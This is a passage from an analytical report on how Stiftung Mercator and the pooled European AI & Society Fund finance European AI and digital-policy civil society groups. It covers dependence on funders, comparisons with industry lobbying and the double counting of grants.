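Mercator's 55 percent at interface is a share of donations, while its 53 percent at MERICS is a share of the whole budget, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Mercator provides 38 percent of interface's whole budget, which is clearly less than at MERICS, though a funder of that size is still hard to replace. These organisations are not a fair sample of Berlin, since all of them are known to receive Mercator money. Including groups that receive none would lower the average.

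### Brussels

Mercator's direct support is much harder to find in Brussels. Of the nine digital grants listed earlier, only the one to the Network of European Foundations went to Brussels. None went to European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, or to CDT Europe, the Brussels office of an American digital rights organisation. The nine come from only the first part of an alphabetical list, so they are weak evidence that Mercator gives those groups nothing. Some foundation money reaches Brussels groups through the European AI & Society Fund.

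Mercator can support work on European law without funding anyone in Brussels. AlgorithmWatch argues in Berlin about how Germany should apply the AI Act, and interface makes proposals on the EU's cybersecurity law. Counting recipients by office address would miss this work, but Berlin groups cannot fully replace people who follow negotiations in the European Parliament daily.

The technology industry spends far more, about 151 million euros a year on lobbying the EU institutions, up over 50 percent from four years earlier (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* attributes the estimate to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which used companies' declarations in the EU transparency register. The groups also estimated that 890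 full-time lobbyists worked on technology policy, up from 699 in 2023.

A newer figure of 73 million euros, in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), covers only the industry's 23 largest spenders, each declaring at least a million euros, so it does not mean that spending has halved. Their combined budgets have grown by 58 percent since 2020.

The industry spends 151 million euros a year on EU lobbying, and in six days spends as much as interface took in during all of 2025. The gap in lobbying spending is even wider, because most of interface's money pays for research. More grants alone would not have brought more civil society organisations to five European Commission workshops on the Commission's plan to loosen digital rules. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

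### Depending on one funder

These budgets are so small that a foundation can become very important to a think tank by giving it less than a million euros a year. The main danger is that the foundation stops giving. At the end of 2025, interface had 875,000 euros of its own capital, close to what Mercator had paid that year, so it could perhaps replace Mercator's money for a year by spending all of it. It also had 2.27 million euros in the bank, but it might have to repay 1.29 million in donations.

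Agora has much less protection. Its capital stood at 121,000 euros after a loss of 386,000 in 2025, according to Dr. Wassermann Audit. That equals about a month of its current funding. The loss may partly reflect when Agora books its grants, but Agora could hardly survive without its owner.

A subtler worry is that funders could influence the work. interface's editorial independence rule gives funders no say over its topics, methods, proposals or public positions. interface also limits each company's donations to 5 percent of its budget and generally refuses money from companies that its work directly affects. MERICS likewise bars clients, partners and members from influencing its strategy and research results.

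Such rules can stop a funder from rewriting a paper, but they have less effect on which papers get written. The Mercator money on interface's list is for particular programmes. The think tank says it finds new subjects through its own projects and talks with experts, and it may well choose a subject before looking for a funder, but a subject that no foundation wants to pay for will probably not get a researcher. There is a cap on company money but none on foundation money. Interface counted 27 funders for 2024, which is only partly reassuring because ten of them were clients paying fees.

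A funder can also get agreeable research without interfering, by choosing organisations that already agree with it. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, makes this argument about think tanks funded by large technology companies. The think tanks' researchers may sincerely believe their analysis, but the companies pay for it because it mostly supports their positions. SOMO contrasts companies with charitable trusts, and the difference matters because Mercator does not earn more when a competition case succeeds. But Mercator has political aims and can still prefer groups that share them.

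AI transparency registers are a possible example. AlgorithmWatch wants Germany to create a public list of the AI systems its authorities use. Mercator registered talks with a member of the Bundestag in 2024 about whether such a list was necessary and how it should work, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines KI-Transparenzregisters* (2026). This shows a shared interest, but not that Mercator gave AlgorithmWatch the idea. AlgorithmWatch could just as easily have influenced Mercator.

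There is some evidence against Mercator having a strong influence on interface's work. Four of the nine policy proposals in interface's latest register entry are about cybersecurity, a programme that Hewlett and the German Foreign Office fund and that Mercator's grants do not mention. Another proposal calls for competition measures against AI summaries in search results, which fits Mercator's priorities well. Mercator's growing share has evidently not displaced the other work so far.

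AlgorithmWatch makes a more positive case for large grants in *From evidence to impact*, its undated announcement of an earlier three-year grant from Mercator. It argues that any one of Germany's big environmental groups probably has more money than all the country's digital rights campaigns combined, and that digital rights groups need support to become better known before they can build stable finances of their own. That is plausible, but the 2025 figures suggest that AlgorithmWatch is still some way from that stability, as three foundations supplied about 41 percent of its donations.

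Refusing a dominant foundation may leave a group smaller, or push it towards government or company money, which has its own problems. A long core grant can also give researchers more freedom than ten short projects, each with its own deliverables. AlgorithmWatch's mix of several foundations of similar size is safer than interface's mix, because AlgorithmWatch could have lost Mercator's money in 2025 and still kept 88 percent of its donations.

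Agora is a different case because Mercator owns it. Shareholders of a German limited company normally appoint and dismiss its managers, which ordinary donors cannot do. Agora's researchers may still reach their own conclusions, but it would be a mistake to count their support for a Mercator position as independent.

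## What the pooled fund's records and surveys show

### From seven partners to eighteen

The European AI & Society Fund, called the European AI Fund until 2023, is the most likely route for Mercator's money to reach groups in Brussels. It began with talks among funders at Mozilla's Berlin office in 2019. The funders agreed that civil society groups, not only large technology companies, should have a real say in AI policy, according to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*. The Fund launched in September 2020 with seven founding partners: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. The first co-chairs came from Mozilla and Luminate rather than Mercator, according to Stiftung Mercator's *New European AI Fund to shape the direction of AI in Europe* (2020).

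The Fund offered 1 million euros in its first call. It raised this to 1.55 million and chose 16 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and EDRi, according to the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*. By then it had ten partners, among them Robert Bosch Stiftung, which must have joined in late 2020 or 2021. The Fund's early strategy drew on a 2020 paper by interface on the kinds of expertise civil society needs to influence AI policy, such as technical knowledge and the ability to bring test cases to court.

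The European AI & Society Fund had 14 partners in June 2023 and 17 at the end of 2024. During 2024 it awarded 3.5 million euros and raised more than 5 million, according to the Fund's *Our impact in 2024*. The Dutch Postcode Loterij, a lottery that supports charities, had become the 18th partner by March 2026. Including two former partners, the Fund has had 20 partners since 2020. Its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the Fund raised 10 million euros from the 18 partners in 18 months and has awarded 13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020.

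The Network of European Foundations (NEF), which hosts the Fund, reports in its *State of Play* (2026) that partners have contributed over 10.5 million euros since 2020, but that the Fund has distributed over 13.6 million. The first figure may be out of date, since it also appears in the 2025 edition. Or it may cover cash received, while the second covers grants that the Fund has approved and will pay out over several years. Commitments were probably higher than either figure. A job advertisement on PolitJobs, apparently from 2024, puts them at over 7.5 million euros, and the later fundraising would bring them to about 17.5 million.

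An earlier version of the European AI & Society Fund's *About Us* page has a higher total for awards, 14.5 million euros. It includes 14 research fellows as well as organisations, which could explain the difference.

### How the money moves and who decides

A foundation that joins the Fund makes a grant to NEF, which handles the Fund's finances and administration. The Fund's own staff invite applications, and the chosen groups receive grants in the Fund's name. According to InfluenceWatch, an American website critical of left-leaning funders, NEF's general assembly approves the projects NEF hosts, but each project has a steering committee that represents the foundations paying for it.

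The European AI & Society Fund gives every partner a seat on its Steering Committee, which helps set the strategy. Partners can also join working groups, for example to select new grantees. The Fund's directors report to the committee, which adopted a new five-year strategy in December 2025.

Mercator and Luminate now co-chair the committee. The Fund's partner page does not explain how the committee votes or whether larger donors have more votes. If each partner has one vote, a foundation can pay a few percent of the budget and still help direct all of it. As co-chair, Mercator presumably has more influence than its contribution alone would give it.

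Other organisations fund and administer some of the grants that carry the Fund's name. In 2024 the Fund invited applications for fellowships on AI and market power. Open Society Foundations supported the programme and the Institute of International Education, an American non-profit, administered it, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024). The subject is also one of Mercator's main themes, but that does not show that Mercator funded the fellowships.

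### Who belongs and who does not

In March 2026 Mercator, Robert Bosch Stiftung, Luminate and Open Society Foundations were partners in the pooled fund. Bertelsmann Stiftung was not listed as a partner at the launch or when the first grants were made, so it joined later, and it had left by November 2025.

Coefficient Giving is on neither the current nor the former list. The Fund interviewed it in 2021, but the two have quite different views of the problem. In 2023 the Fund complained that Silicon Valley money was flowing into effective altruism, a movement closely linked to Coefficient Giving, and that the money had helped spread the idea that AI threatens human existence. Their differences make a joint strategy hard to imagine, but they are not evidence that either side turned the other down.

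### What single partners pay

The Fund does not list each partner's contribution, but a few are public. The Ford Foundation and the Fund itself have published these:

| Partner | Amount | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 350,000 dollars | March 2023 to February 2025 | 175,000 dollars |
| Ford | 450,000 dollars | June 2025 to May 2028 | 150,000 dollars |
| Luminate | 1 million dollars | Not stated | Unknown |
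| Postcode Loterij | 1 million euros | Not stated | Unknown |

Ford's newer grant is larger but runs for three years instead of two, so its yearly support has fallen by 14 percent.

Mercator's regular contribution to the Fund is unknown. The nearest evidence is the 250,000 euros it gave NEF for transatlantic exchange on AI policy from September 2024 to November 2025. The Fund probably ran this project, since AI is its whole subject and NEF's other fund with a technology programme, Civitates, lists Mercator's Swiss sister foundation as a partner but not the foundation in Essen. But Mercator's description of the project does not mention the Fund, and Mercator also pays for other work at NEF, including a study of mining in the Western Balkans. Even if the Fund did run the project, the 250,000 euros may have come on top of a regular contribution.

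The firm limits on that contribution are too wide to be much use. Postcode Loterij and Ford supplied about 1.4 million of the 10 million euros raised in 18 months, so Mercator and the other 15 partners together gave about 8.6 million. What membership usually costs provides a better guess. Ford pays roughly 130,000 euros a year, and Civitates has set a minimum of 100,000. An equal split of the Fund's 2026 budget of 3.5 million euros would be about 194,000 per partner, and the transatlantic grant works out at about 214,000 a year.

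Mercator might therefore pay between 100,000 and 250,000 euros a year, or 3 to 7 percent of the Fund's 2026 budget. It could well pay more, since it is a founder and co-chair.

### A recent grant round

In 2025 the Fund invited 24 of its grantees to apply for renewed funding and chose 14. It ended its support for the other ten. The 14 share 1.8 million euros until the end of 2027, and eight of them can receive unrestricted money, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*.

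EDRi received 120,000 euros, partly to coordinate civil society groups that monitor how EU countries enforce the AI Act. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, received 105,000 euros for a centre that helps others use EU law against large technology companies. The largest published grant, 200,000 euros, went to a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Many large technology companies are based in Ireland, so its regulators matter to the rest of Europe.

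The average grant is about 64,000 euros a year, less than a sixth of the 412,500 euros a year that AlgorithmWatch will get from Mercator. The average grant is perhaps enough for one policy officer, which can make a real difference to a group outside the technology field. The European Disability Forum used to rely on digital rights groups for advice and now has a full-time AI policy officer, its director says in the European AI & Society Fund's *About Us*.

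Demand for grants far exceeds what the Fund can pay for. The European AI & Society Fund reports that 159 organisations applied to one of its smaller programmes in 2023 and seven received grants. Despite successful fundraising, its budget fell from 4.5 million euros in 2025 to 3.5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it was advertising another 2 million euros for Building Narrative Power, according to DevelopmentAid's *Call for proposals* (2026). The programme is meant to counter the industry's influence over how people understand AI.

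### What foundations and grantees told the Fund

The Fund has twice studied why more foundations do not pay for this work. The European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* draws on interviews that Julia Reinhardt, a former German diplomat, held with four American and ten European foundations in June and July 2021. Three of the ten European foundations usually receive grants rather than make them, which leaves seven funders in the European sample.

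Some foundations ruled out pooled funds on principle. Others disliked the compromises involved, or felt that a pool did not suit their practice of giving core funding directly. Those in favour wanted to reach countries they did not know, learn from the Fund's staff and support larger projects than they could alone. None of the European foundations had "AI" in a programme title, and their budgets for technology and society were typically 1 to 3 million euros a year.

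For *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), the European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees, interviewed 11 European foundations that were not its partners and researched another 32. It was supporting 30 organisations at the time. The survey was voluntary and confidential, and grantees could answer in any format, so their answers are hard to compare.

Many grantees said they would have to cut back or stop their work on AI if the Fund did not renew its support. Some offered staff only short contracts because they had too little core funding. Even well-known digital rights groups had fairly small budgets. Groups established in other fields, such as health or the environment, were more secure, but their AI work could still end with the grant. This reported dependence on the Fund is plausible, given how little other income many of these groups have, though grantees have a reason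 to stress their needs to a funder and the Fund has a reason to repeat them to possible partners.

Two thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of the Fund's partners. They relied heavily on Open Society Foundations, Robert Bosch Stiftung and Luminate, especially for core funding, and several worried about strategy discussions at some of these foundations. Open Society announced its European cuts the same year. Mercator was not among the three foundations the Fund named, which suggests that it mattered less to this group than it does to interface or Agora. Foundations also served Germany better than countries such as Spain and Poland.

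The foundations outside the Fund were interested in AI but slow to pay for work on it. Some staff thought the subject too technical, and some managers feared it would distract from their existing causes. A foundation usually acted only when a trustee or programme manager pushed for it. Several foundations were glad to attend the Fund's events but hesitated even to ask their trustees about joining.

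The Fund has since had mixed success in recruiting the funders interviewed in 2021 and 2023. Of the seven European funders interviewed in 2021, Adessium, Limelight and Compagnia di San Paolo have joined. MacArthur, from the American group, has joined too. Of the 11 interviewed in 2023, only Fondation de France was a partner by March 2026. The 2021 study recommended that the Fund find partners in southern and eastern Europe. The Fund now has an Italian partner but still has none from eastern Europe.

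In 2023 the grantees were trying to shape the AI Act, and now they are also defending it against the European Commission's plan to loosen digital rules. The survey answers are more than three years old, so the two-thirds figure may no longer hold.

### Counting the same money twice

The overlap between direct and pooled grants can inflate the total for foundation money. Suppose that in one year a foundation pays 200,000 euros into the Fund and 100,000 directly to a watchdog. The Fund, which has a budget of 3.5 million, gives the same watchdog 60,000.

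| What one counts | Euros |
|---|---|
| Money leaving the foundation | 300,000 |
| Money reaching the watchdog | 160,000 |
| Foundation's grants plus the Fund's grant | 360,000 |
| Foundation's money at the watchdog, direct and through the Fund | about 103,400 |

The sum of 360,000 euros includes part of the foundation's money twice. To avoid this, one can count what foundations pay out and ignore the Fund's grants, or count what groups receive and ignore payments to NEF. The last row assumes that each partner supplies the same share of every grant as it does of the Fund's budget. If Mercator supplies 3 to 7 percent of that budget, it accounts for only about 2,000 to 4,000 of the 60,000 euros a year that EDRi gets from the Fund.

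The overlap can also make an organisation's funding look more secure than it is. Mercator, Bosch and Open Society have all funded AlgorithmWatch directly, and they are partners in the Fund, which has also supported it. If one of them lost interest in AI, AlgorithmWatch could lose a direct grant, and the Fund could have less to give.

### Pooled or direct grants

Pooling helps small or distant groups. A German foundation may have no one who can judge a surveillance project in Greece or a court case in Spain, both of which the Fund supports. Funding from 18 partners is also less vulnerable if one of them changes its mind, and a group can criticise a policy that one partner likes without risking its whole grant.

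The partners also benefit. The Hewlett Foundation says membership has helped it work out how Europe fits into its new AI grantmaking. This help is useful to a funder entering the field but probably less useful to Mercator, which already has its own digital team.

Direct grants are better than pooled funding for building an institution. Mercator can promise AlgorithmWatch four years of core funding because it knows the organisation and doesn't need 17 other funders to agree. Direct funding also avoids paying for a second team to choose and supervise grantees. Pooled funding can also be unreliable, and ten groups lost theirs in 2025.

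Pooled grants look like a good supplement to direct grants but a poor replacement for them. Most foundations seem to agree, since the 2023 study found that joining a pool usually does not replace a foundation's own programme. The Fund can also help its grantees find direct funding. Some of its partners do not accept unsolicited applications, and the Fund's staff have begun suggesting suitable grantees to partners looking for new ones.
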